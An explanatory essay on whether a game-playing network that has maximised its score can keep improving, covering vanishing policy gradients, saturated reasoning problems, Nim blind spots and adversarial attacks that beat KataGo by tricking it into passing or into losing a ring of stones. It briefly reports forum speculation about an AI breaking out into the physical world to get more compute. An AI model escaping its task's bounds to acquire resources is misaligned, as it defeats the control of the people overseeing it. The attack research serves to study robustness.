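# Can a network that has maximised its score on a simple game keep getting more capable?

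## The claim and the example of a solved game

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the function gives useful outputs. Games have long served as a testing ground for neural networks because the rules are short and every finished game has a clear result. In a small game, a network can reach the maximum score and stay there, and people disagree about what happens if training then continues. One view is that the network is at equilibrium, meaning it has learned everything its training data contains and will gain no further capability. The opposing view is that more training can still improve it, or that the data contains more than it has learned so far.

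### How a network learns a game

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns placing X and O on a three-by-three grid, and the first to fill a line of three wins. The network receives a position as nine numbers, one per square, with 1 for its own mark, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square. Its layers multiply these numbers by the weights and add them up to produce nine new numbers, one per square. A last step drops the occupied squares and turns the remaining outputs $z$ into probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so that they are positive and sum to one. The resulting rule, which gives each possible move a probability in each position, is the network's policy. The weights start out random, so the play is more or less random too.

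The network then plays games against an opponent, and the computer draws each move from the network's probabilities when it is the network's turn. Each game ends with a result, say 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the score is the average result over the games played. In self-play, the network plays against itself or an earlier version, so it generates its own training games.

What remains is to adjust the weights. The gradient is the direction and size of the change in the weights that would most improve the training objective. In the simplest method the objective is the expected score, and every move in a finished game contributes

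$$(R - b)\,\nabla \log p(\text{move}),$$

where $R$ is the result of the game, $b$ is the network's usual result, and $\nabla \log p(\text{move})$ is the change in the weights that makes the move just played more likely. A better result than usual raises the probability of the moves in that game, and a worse one lowers it.

In one position, for example, three squares are free and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The computer draws the move with probability 0.2 and the network wins, so $R$ is 1. The usual result is 0.6, so the multiplier is 0.4. If the update acts directly on the three outputs with a step size of 1, they change by −0.20, −0.12 and +0.32, and the new probabilities are about 0.43, 0.28 and 0.29. This single win raises the move's probability from 20 to 29 per cent, even though an earlier move may have won the game or the opponent may have blundered. Over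 thousands of games such accidents mostly average out.

Working out which move deserved the credit is known as the credit assignment problem. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, avoids it by searching for better moves during play. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's notes to a 2026 episode with the AI researcher Eric Jang, AlphaGo searches through possible continuations at every turn and finds a better move than the policy alone would give. That move then serves as the training target, so there is no need to wait for the end of the game and guess which moves deserved credit.

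Training of this second kind reduces a loss, commonly $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the target move. The loss can keep falling after the score has stopped rising. A network that always plays its likeliest move scores the same whether it gives the right move a probability of 60 per cent or 99 per cent, but its loss in that position is 0.51 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

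Saturation means that the training score is at its maximum and cannot show further improvement. Equilibrium is a setting of the weights at which the expected training update is zero. (Game theorists use "equilibrium" for a different condition, in which no player gains by changing strategy.) Capability means what the network can do on positions or tasks it did not train on. Experimenters usually measure it with a held-out test, which uses examples they kept out of training.

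### The claim and the replies to it

In 2023, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk, stated the claim clearly. The comment was on *Full Transcript*, the text of a Bankless podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had spoken of an AI crossing a threshold at which it can write the next AI. The commenter, whose account now shows only as anonymous and who said they worked on the software that runs AI models, accepted that such a system would improve itself for a while, but said it would then hit a bottleneck. The bottleneck might be computing power, money and robots, or the difficulty of the tasks in its training environment.

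For a small game, the bottleneck that matters is task difficulty. The commenter wrote that once a system has solved its tasks as far as they allow, the reward gradients go to zero or oscillate, and "there is no signal to cause development of more intelligence". The commenter compared this to an operational amplifier, an electronic component whose output rises under feedback until the supply voltage limits it. Later in the thread, the commenter wrote that on a large benchmark of human-designed tasks, improvement would continue until the reward gradient approached zero, at a "low superintelligence", because people write the tests and can think of only so much to test.

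The main reply came from a user named abramdemski, who mentioned a doctorate in computer science. He agreed that improvement has to level off somewhere but disputed where. He argued that training can help even after the loss is minimal, citing research on grokking, a late jump in held-out accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. He qualified this by saying that the process stops only when the loss, including regularisation penalties, reaches its global minimum. These penalties are extra terms that favour simpler settings of the weights, so the loss can still fall after the errors are gone. He also replied that engineers who exhaust a benchmark add harder problems to it, and that a system as able as the engineers could do the same.

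The commenter replied to the point about grokking that the limit was theoretical and that the training runs in question had been nowhere near it. That is a fair answer, but it weakens the claim, because if a network can make no errors on its training data and still be far from the limit, a perfect training result no longer shows that the network has reached it. The commenter and abramdemski hardly disagreed about harder tasks. The commenter's own design had people adding tasks whenever the system failed at something in the real world, and abramdemski quoted that line back. Their remaining dispute is about a fixed set of tasks.

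The commenter also argued that noise in the data limits what any algorithm can extract from it, however much computing power is available, so past some point progress needs new measurements. abramdemski again granted the limit but thought it extremely high for a machine with unbounded computation. For a machine with bounded computation, he thought the dispute was still about how quickly returns diminish.

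Neither of them ran an experiment, and both had in mind a hypothetical system with roughly human abilities across many tasks. A small network that plays one simple game is much more limited, but the claim is much easier to test on it, because the set of tasks really is fixed and nobody has to estimate the abilities of a machine that does not exist.

### AlphaZero, trained on Go for ever

An older form of the question appeared in the comments on Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report in which Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI will arrive as a collection of services for particular tasks, with no need for a single general agent. One reader objected that a system can easily break out of the limits its designers intend, because the designers cannot tell where those limits have gaps. A user named ESRogs replied that it depends on how bounded the task is. His example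 was AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned by self-play. He asked whether it would eventually try to break out into the physical world to get more computing power if someone just kept training it on Go.

ESRogs thought AlphaZero could become vastly superhuman at Go without anything like this happening. ESRogs added that, with enough computation, it might stumble on a sequence of moves that crashes the program, but it would probably find crashes long before it found anything like a way to escape the machine.

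A broader version of the question is whether AlphaZero, trained on Go forever, would become capable of anything besides Go. The way it learns suggests that it would not, or not by much. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) describes a program that learns to predict which moves are better than others and uses those predictions to think a few moves ahead. As the predictions improve, it rejects bad moves sooner and looks further ahead, but all of this is improvement at the game. A robot looking for an office in an unfamiliar building faces a nearly infinite set of possible actions at every instant, and the same article argues that more computing power alone will not close the gap between Go and such a task.

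Drexler's report gives a more general reason. In Shah's gloss, optimisation pushes a network away from generality, because training doesn't reward any part of the network that doesn't help it play Go. But some of what helps at Go may also help elsewhere, such as recognising that two shapes are the same after a rotation, and training would reward that. How much tasks overlap is an empirical question. Another reader of Shah's summary, lemonhope, proposed training two networks on different tasks with their internal layers connected, then checking how large the weights on the connections become. If the processing inside a network that plays Mario is any use for translating Greek, those weights should grow.

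Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, expressed a separate doubt at the time. "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily," he told Quanta Magazine (2018). His doubt was about whether engineers could apply the method to problems beyond board games. Even if they succeeded completely by training new networks on new problems, the old Go network would still only be able to play Go.

Go is also an awkward test case because nobody has solved it on the full-size board, so nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play. In the Bankless thread, the anonymous commenter put them about nine handicap stones above humans and guessed that a perfect player might manage eleven. The claim is about a network that has reached the maximum, and nobody has shown that AlphaZero has.

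### Tic-tac-toe

With tic-tac-toe there is no such doubt, because the whole game is small enough to write out. Dubberly Design Office made a poster of every board and explains how the count shrinks. Nine choices for the opening move, eight for the reply and so on give an upper bound of 986,410 boards over all stages of the game. Many of these are the same board reached by a different order of moves, and removing the duplicates leaves 6,046. Removing boards on which play has continued after a win leaves 5,478. If boards that differ only by a rotation or a reflection count as one, 765 remain. (A square has eight such symmetries, and 5,478 divided by eight is only about 685. The true figure is higher because some boards are their own mirror image or look the same after a turn.)

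Rare Pike's *Tic-Tac-Toe & Game Theory* gives the same figure of 5,478 positions and counts 255,168 possible games. X, who moves first, wins 131,184 of them, O wins 77,904, and the other 46,080 are draws. Fewer than one in five possible games are drawn, but two players who make no mistakes always draw, because neither can force a win.

A short computation proves this. It gives every finished position a value from X's side of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then works backwards. A position with X to move takes the highest value among the positions one move later, and a position with O to move takes the lowest. The empty board comes out at 0. A move is optimal if it secures the best result still achievable, which means that it leaves the value of the position unchanged.

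The computation yields an answer key for every legal position, including those that never occur in training, so an experimenter can check a network's moves against it without an opponent. If the experimenter holds out positions at random for testing, the training set will still contain rotated copies of many of them. Holding out whole families from the 765 makes the test stricter.

### What "it has maximised its score" may mean

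On the weakest reading, the claim means only that the score is at the top of its scale. How much this shows about the network's ability depends on the opponent. Suppose the squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, and the opponent always takes the lowest-numbered free square. A network that plays X on 8, then 9, then 7 completes the bottom row and wins every game, which is the highest possible score. Yet it only ever has to choose a move in three positions, and it makes a mistake in one of them. After X on 8 and O on 1, X can force a win by playing 7, whereas 9 allows a careful opponent to draw. The mistake doesn't lower the network's score because this opponent never takes advantage of it.

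In self-play, the two sides' results always add up to 1, so their average is ½ whether the player is a beginner or perfect. The top of the scale therefore makes no sense as a target for the average.

Someone who says that the score is at its maximum may be making the stronger claim that the network plays optimally in every position that comes up in its games. If two copies of a network have settled on one line of play that ends in a draw, they will repeat the same game for ever. That game contains at most nine decisions, and all of them can be correct. But the training games contain no evidence about how the network would play after a different opening.

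Optimal play in every legal position is a far stronger condition. Game theorists make a similar distinction between weakly and strongly solved games. A game is weakly solved, in Rare Pike's wording, if "a strategy exists that achieves the optimal result from the starting position", and strongly solved if the outcome is known for every legal position. Tic-tac-toe is strongly solved. Even a weak solution requires more than the nine correct decisions, because the strategy must handle every reply an opponent might make. A strong solution also covers the positions that arise only after the player's own blunders.

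The remaining possibility is that the network has learned everything transferable from tic-tac-toe, meaning everything that would help in another task. Candidates include the eight symmetries of the board and the double threat, where a player threatens to complete two lines at once and the opponent can block only one. Both carry over to a four-by-four board. This condition is the hardest to specify, because no answer key lists what is transferable, and perfect play does not guarantee it. A lookup table with an entry for each of the 5,478 positions plays tic-tac-toe perfectly but has no entry for any position on a larger board. A network with the same tic-tac-toe score that has learned the double threat might find a good move there, once someone has adapted its inputs to sixteen squares.

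The claim that a saturated network can't become more capable depends on something close to this last condition. A perfect training score alone shows only that the score can't go any higher.

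## What happens to the learning signal at the maximum score

A network learns from its games only through the gradient, so whether it is at equilibrium depends on how the gradient changes as the score nears its maximum. In a small enough game, we can work this out by hand.

### A game with two moves

Policy gradient methods train a network by following the gradient of its expected score. Up to a constant factor, that gradient is

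$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected score, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to move $a$ in position $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the positions and moves in the network's own games. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected result after playing $a$ in $s$, minus the expected result when the policy picks the move itself. The term $R - b$ in the update rule for tic-tac-toe estimates the advantage from a single game.

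*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable output for every move in every position. The gradient for each output is proportional to how often the position comes up, times the probability of the move, times the move's advantage. If any of these three factors is zero, the output doesn't change.

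Suppose there is one position and two moves. The right move earns 1, the wrong move earns 0, and the policy plays the right one with probability $p$. The expected result is $p$, so the right move has an advantage of $1-p$ and the wrong move an advantage of $-p$. Raising the output for the right move increases its log-probability at a rate of $1-p$ and reduces that of the wrong move at a rate of $p$. Weighting each move by its probability gives

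$$p\,(1-p)(1-p) + (1-p)(-p)(-p) = p(1-p).$$

The gradient is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. When $p$ is close to 1, the gradient is almost equal to the error rate, $1 - p$, so halving the network's errors also roughly halves the signal for correcting those that remain.

Progress therefore slows down. Mei and colleagues proved that the gap between the expected score and its maximum shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates, and that this method can't do better than that. In the two-move game, starting from $p = 0.5$ with their step size of 0.4, the policy reaches 90 per cent after about 16 updates, 99 per cent after about 130 and 99.9 per cent after about 1,260. It never reaches 100 per cent, because that would need an infinite gap between the two outputs. (The proof assumes the exact gradient, averaged over all possible games. Real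 training estimates it from a sample.)

Whether the score looks perfect also depends on how the experimenter measures it. If the network always plays its most likely move in the test, it scores 100 per cent as soon as $p$ passes 0.5, where the gradient is largest. If it samples its moves from the policy, a network with $p = 0.99$ still has about a 37 per cent chance of playing 100 games without a mistake. So the learning signal can be either strong or weak when the measured score is perfect.

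### Drawn games and groups of identical answers

Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so the result $R$ of every game between them is ½. The usual result $b$ is also ½, so $R - b$ is zero in every game, not just on average, and each game contributes nothing to the learning signal.

The same thing happens to large language models that train on maths problems, and because it wastes a lot of expensive computation, researchers have studied it closely. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

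$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If every answer is right, each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero as well, so the formula is strictly zero divided by zero, and by convention programmers set the advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward then contributes no gradient at all, whatever the weights.

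If each answer is right with probability $p$, all 16 answers in a group are right with probability $p^{16}$. That is about 85 per cent of groups at $p = 0.99$ and 98 per cent at $p = 0.999$. Most of the remaining groups contain one wrong answer, and their updates are strong because the wrong answer gets an advantage of about −3.9 and each of the fifteen right ones about +0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the signal fade more slowly as $p$ approaches 1. In large groups the average signal is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which at $p = 0.99$ is about ten times $p(1-p)$, but it still falls to zero.

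*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong that discards these groups. It samples 16 answers to each problem, drops every problem whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Without this step, the share of fully solved problems kept rising during training, so each batch had fewer problems to learn from and the gradient became noisier. Adding the step to a system that already had the team's other improvements raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change.

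The filter moves the updates to other problems but extracts nothing more from the solved ones. A network whose whole task is tic-tac-toe has no other problems once it has solved every position. Filtering also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write full answers before the program can discard them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to save this compute by predicting each problem's difficulty first. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that, with a fixed group size, the filter discards problems the model gets right nearly every time, even though they still have some signal left. It varies the number of answers per problem instead.

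Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested how much signal is left. They had a small language model answer each of 7,500 maths problems 128 times. It was right every time on 2,455 of them, and right between 121 and 127 times on another 2,147. Ordinary further training on those 2,147 problems raised its average score on five maths benchmarks only from 40.6 to 40.7 per cent. The team then took one of the model's rare wrong answers to each problem, cut it off at a point from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. The average rose to 44.5 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent after training on the same number of new problems of medium difficulty.

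Nearly solved problems therefore did contain something to learn, but ordinary sampling almost never reached it. In tic-tac-toe, the equivalent would be to start training games from positions just after a rare blunder. But the method needs at least one failure to start from, and Kim and colleagues left out the 2,455 problems on which they had seen no failures.

Other methods create an advantage when the rewards are all the same. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), RL-ZVP does this using entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability at each step of the answer. The benefit seems small. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which is mainly about problems the model always gets wrong, found that RL-ZVP improved on GRPO by 0.1 to 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that uncertainty doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad, and proposes estimating whether each step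 is correct. When trained only on groups with identical rewards, its method did 3.2 per cent better on average than RL-ZVP. Both methods take the extra signal from the model's own probabilities.

### Losses that never reach their minimum

A network can also learn tic-tac-toe from an answer key, by reducing the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, for each listed move. In the two-move game, the gradient of this loss has size $1-p$, compared with $p(1-p)$ for the expected score. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, switching from the expected score to the log-probability of success divides the gradient by $p$. This makes the gradient much larger when the network is nearly always wrong. At $p = 0.01$, it is 0.99 instead of 0.0099. At $p = 0.99$, it is 0.01 instead of 0.0099, so near the maximum the choice of objective makes almost no difference to the average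 signal.

In practice, a policy gradient method's updates are usually zero until the network samples a mistake. Training with the answer key produces a small update on every example, whether or not the network makes a mistake.

Those pushes never stop. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed linear classifiers, which multiply the inputs by weights and add up the results, on data that some setting of the weights classifies without error. Once every example is on the correct side, doubling all the weights leaves each classification the same but makes it more confident, so the loss falls. Doubling them again lowers it further. There is no finite setting at which the loss is at its minimum or its gradient is zero. They proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are

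$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a fixed direction and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss itself falls roughly as $1/t$. Logarithmic growth is very slow. The $\log t$ term takes a thousand steps to reach 6.9 and a million to reach twice that.

As the weights grow, they also turn towards $\hat{w}$, the direction with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. This moves the boundary. The training examples keep their classifications, but an unseen example close to the boundary can end up on the other side. The margin approaches its maximum at a rate of only $1/\log t$, so it is still changing long after the training error has reached zero.

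Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a deep network to recognise small images. Between passes 2,000 and 4,000 through the data, the training error stayed at zero. The size of the last layer's weights grew from 25.9 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003, but the error on held-out images fell only from 8.92 to 8.9 per cent. *Position* (2026) cites work by Lyu and Li that extends the margin result to a class of deep networks and reports margins that keep growing on two image datasets. The direction in which the weights grow depends on the training algorithm. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, didn't converge to the largest margin.

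An answer key for tic-tac-toe behaves like this if it lists one move per position and the network can fit them all. Positions where every legal move is equally good are different. For example, all nine opening moves lead to a draw under perfect play. If the key gives each of them a probability of one ninth, the loss for that position is lowest when the network's nine outputs are equal, which it can achieve exactly with finite weights.

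### What still moves the weights

Most training runs add other terms to the objective, and these keep changing the weights when the rewards provide no signal. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. In the two-move game, this shrinking pulls the outputs together while the reward pushes them apart. With a step size of 1 and a decay of 0.1 per cent per update, the two effects balance at $p \approx 0.997$, so the weights stay finite and the score settles slightly below the maximum. In larger networks, weight decay can also improve accuracy on held-out examples.

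An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability across moves, usually so that it keeps trying different ones. Mei and colleagues showed that with a bonus of strength $\tau$, the best policy is the softmax of the rewards divided by $\tau$. For rewards of 1 and 0 and $\tau = 0.25$, this policy gives the right move a probability of 0.982, so it makes a mistake in nearly 2 per cent of games. Training would push a network that had reached 0.999 back down towards 0.982. The gap to this imperfect policy closes exponentially, whereas without the bonus the gap to a perfect policy shrinks only as $1/t$.

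Language-model training often includes a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates its effect with 190 maths problems on which a small model's 512 answers were either all right or all wrong. The advantage vanished on these problems, and the penalty dominated the updates. The paper concludes that such problems mainly hold the model close to its starting point and do little to make it more capable.

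Discounting can bring back a signal from the game itself. It multiplies a result by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of moves the network took to get there and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a win on the third move is worth 0.73 and a win on the fourth is worth 0.66. Both score 1 without discounting, so a network that already wins every game can still learn to win in fewer moves. Discounting gives no signal to two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, because they always draw, and a draw always fills all nine squares.

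Sampling noise moves the weights even where the average update is zero. If the program's estimate of the usual result is 0.45 and every game is a draw, $R - b$ is 0.05, and each game makes the moves just played slightly more likely, whatever they were. These changes cancel out over all possible games, but a training run contains only some of them, so the weights drift. Adam can make this worse because, when every gradient in a batch is small, its rescaling enlarges them, including their noise.

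Drift matters most when several moves are equally good. Mei and colleagues point out that the score then depends on the total probability of the best moves, so once that total is 1, the score is the same however the policy divides it. Before the total reaches 1, even the exact gradient favours the good move that is already more likely. Suppose two moves both earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while a wrong move has 0.1 and earns 0. The gradients for the two good moves are 0.06 and 0.03, so the first move's lead grows, although it is no better. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can shift between the nine openings without its score changing.

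Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published experiment to this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, they trained a small language model on a single maths problem. Its accuracy on that problem came close to 100 per cent within 100 steps. After about 1,400 steps, its answers to the same problem mixed correct working with unreadable text in several languages. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the unreadable text did not lower it. Answers to the test problems stayed readable, although continued updates can do real damage in other settings.

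The training also included an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, so the result does not isolate the effect of drift. The rewards may still have provided a learning signal too. Wang and colleagues sampled 128 groups of eight answers at every step, and at 99 per cent accuracy about ten of those groups would contain a mistake. A large enough sample can therefore provide a usable signal even when reported accuracy is nearly 100 per cent.

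### When "equilibrium" is the right word

The expected update to the network is zero if the expected score is the only objective and every move the network might play, in every position its training games reach, secures the best possible result. A network with a softmax output usually only comes close to this, because it always gives mistakes some probability, but after long training the difference can be too small to matter.

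At this equilibrium, if noise makes a mistake more likely, the mistake has a negative advantage and the gradient makes it less likely again. But the gradient does not oppose shifts from one perfect policy to another. The equilibrium is therefore a range of weights with the same score, and the network can drift within that range.

A zero gradient also doesn't show that the score is at its maximum. In the two-move game the gradient is 0.0099 at both $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$, so a network that nearly always loses gets as weak a signal as one that nearly always wins. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, that when a model's possible outputs for an input all earn nearly the same reward, the expected gradient for that input is close to zero, however low the reward is. In three of the seven text datasets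 they examined, a considerable number of inputs had poor rewards and were stuck there because of near-zero gradients.

The score can also stay flat for a long time below the maximum. Mei and colleagues give an example in which three moves earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to optimal within 100 updates. Another started with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, drifted towards the second-best move, and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. In the middle of that run the score was steady at about 0.9, and an observer might well have concluded that training was over. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems on which the same method can take exponentially long to make real progress.

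Finally, the gradient is zero for any position that never comes up, even if the network plays it badly. Mei and colleagues constructed a case in which training leaves out one starting position and settles permanently on a policy that isn't optimal there. If games then start from that position and the network is still equally likely to choose the right or the wrong move, the gradient for that choice is 0.25, the largest possible in the two-move game.

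## Why a top score does not show that the game is fully learned

The gradient is zero for positions that never come up, and such positions do not affect the score either. Against a given opponent, the gap between the network's expected score and the best possible one is

$$\sum_s d(s)\,e(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is how often position $s$ comes up per game and $e(s)$ is how far the network's move there lowers, on average, the best result it could still get. If $d(s)$ is zero, the network can play that position as badly as it likes and keep a perfect score.

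A different opponent changes $d(s)$ without changing the network. Suppose a network always loses from one winning position, which comes up once in a million training games. This lowers its average score by one millionth of a point per game, which no experimenter would notice. But an opponent who can force that position in every game beats the same network every time.

Positions that arise only after mistakes become rarer with more self-play. If a position requires three mistakes and the network makes each of them with probability 0.01, the position comes up about once in a million games. Once training has cut each probability to 0.001, the position comes up about once in a billion games.

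Even a thorough opponent leaves many positions in a small game untested. Tic-tac-toe has 2,423 legal positions in which it is X's turn. If X follows one fixed strategy and O tries every possible reply, at most 633 of them can occur. The score doesn't measure how well the network plays the rest. The network may still play them well, because it uses the same weights for every position and what it learns in one affects its moves in others.

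### Nim, where every right move is known

Nim is a good test because a simple rule gives the winning moves in every position. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The rule uses the heap sizes written in binary. Heaps of 1, 3 and 5 are 001, 011 and 101, so the left, middle and right columns contain one, one and three 1s, all odd numbers. The winning move is to take three counters from the heap of 5, leaving 2, or 010. The columns then contain zero, two and two 1s, all even numbers. The opponent has to change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make every column even again. An empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps making every column even takes the last counter.

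Parity is whether a count is odd or even, and miscounting by one changes it. Nim depends on parity, so one hidden heap can make the rest of the board useless for judging who is winning, whereas a partly covered chess position still gives some idea.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) calls a player a "champion" if it has in effect a weak solution, which covers play from the start, and an "expert" if it has a strong one, which covers every legal position. One of its examples has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a single counter and neither player can change the result. A network that always moves first can therefore win every game after learning one move. If the heap of two is still there later, the right move depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even,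 which the network did not need to learn to win from the start.

Zhou and Riis then trained AlphaZero-style programs on larger versions of the game. Each program had a network with two outputs, a policy for choosing moves and a value that estimated who would win. As in AlphaGo, the network guided a search, and the policy learned to imitate the moves the search preferred. The value learned from the results of self-play games. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. They checked the value against the exact solution for every position in the five-heap game and for 10,000 random positions in each of the other two.

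| Heaps | Positions | Search simulations per move | Value network picks the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

The policy got worse in the same way. With five heaps, its top-ranked move was right far more often than a random one, but with seven it was right only about as often as a random one.

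The usual signs of progress gave little indication of this. Training losses fell on all three boards, and the programs' ratings generally rose, although the seven-heap rating levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. These ratings came from matches against earlier versions of the same program, and a program can beat them while sharing most of their weaknesses.

The five-heap program learned unevenly. On the starting board, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, and the policy gives it a probability of 97.9 per cent. On a board of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9, but the policy gives 97.4 per cent to taking 8, which loses. More search didn't help. Judging by the shares that Zhou and Riis report, the search tried the winning move only once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million.

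This position arises after one move, if the first player takes two counters from the heap of 7. But the trained policy gives two other opening moves a combined probability of 99.8 per cent. Training adds random noise to the choice of moves, so the position must sometimes occur, but as the network gets better at the opening, it gets less practice at positions that follow a bad first move.

Coverage is only part of the explanation. In a control experiment, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy, and their policy was right about twice as often as the network's. In another experiment, they gave each player separate heaps, so that parity no longer mattered and the best plan was to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds. They conclude that the main obstacle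 is that neural networks have difficulty learning parity, and that noisy training labels make this worse. When a player in a lost position wins because the opponent blunders, that position is labelled as winning.

More training on the same game might have helped to close the gap with five heaps, where the value's accuracy was still rising, but there was no sign that it would with seven. The lookup tables are the clearest case of more training helping, because a table learns nothing about a position until it visits it, and their accuracy rose with the number of different positions they had seen. For a network, extra positions may not be enough, particularly if it is too small to compute the parity of many heaps. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't try every setting or design. For example, their network read the heaps in order, although the order makes no difference in Nim.

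They first released the work in 2022. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) announced the work's publication in the journal *Machine Learning* in March 2026. In that notice, Riis said that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

Blind spots also occur in games that do not depend on parity. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a position from one of its own games in which White could force checkmate in five moves. The program examined more than a million positions without finding the mate.

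### Go programs that lose to weak players

The best-known blind spot of this kind is in Go, where players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained a second program, the attacker, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network during its own search, but it could only make legal moves in the games.

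The first attack tricked KataGo into passing while it was behind on points under the scoring rules it used. The attacker then passed too, ending the game with a win. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule against early passes stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

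The attacker is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which is how far ahead of humans the anonymous LessWrong commenter had said the best programs were.

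KataGo had by then trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, mostly by playing itself, but it still had the weakness. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. With this added training, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games by May 2023, even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

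The repair failed when the attacker trained again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the second, the team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, to see whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness. The table's results up to May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues.

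| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | original ring attack | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
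| KataGo, December 2023 | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

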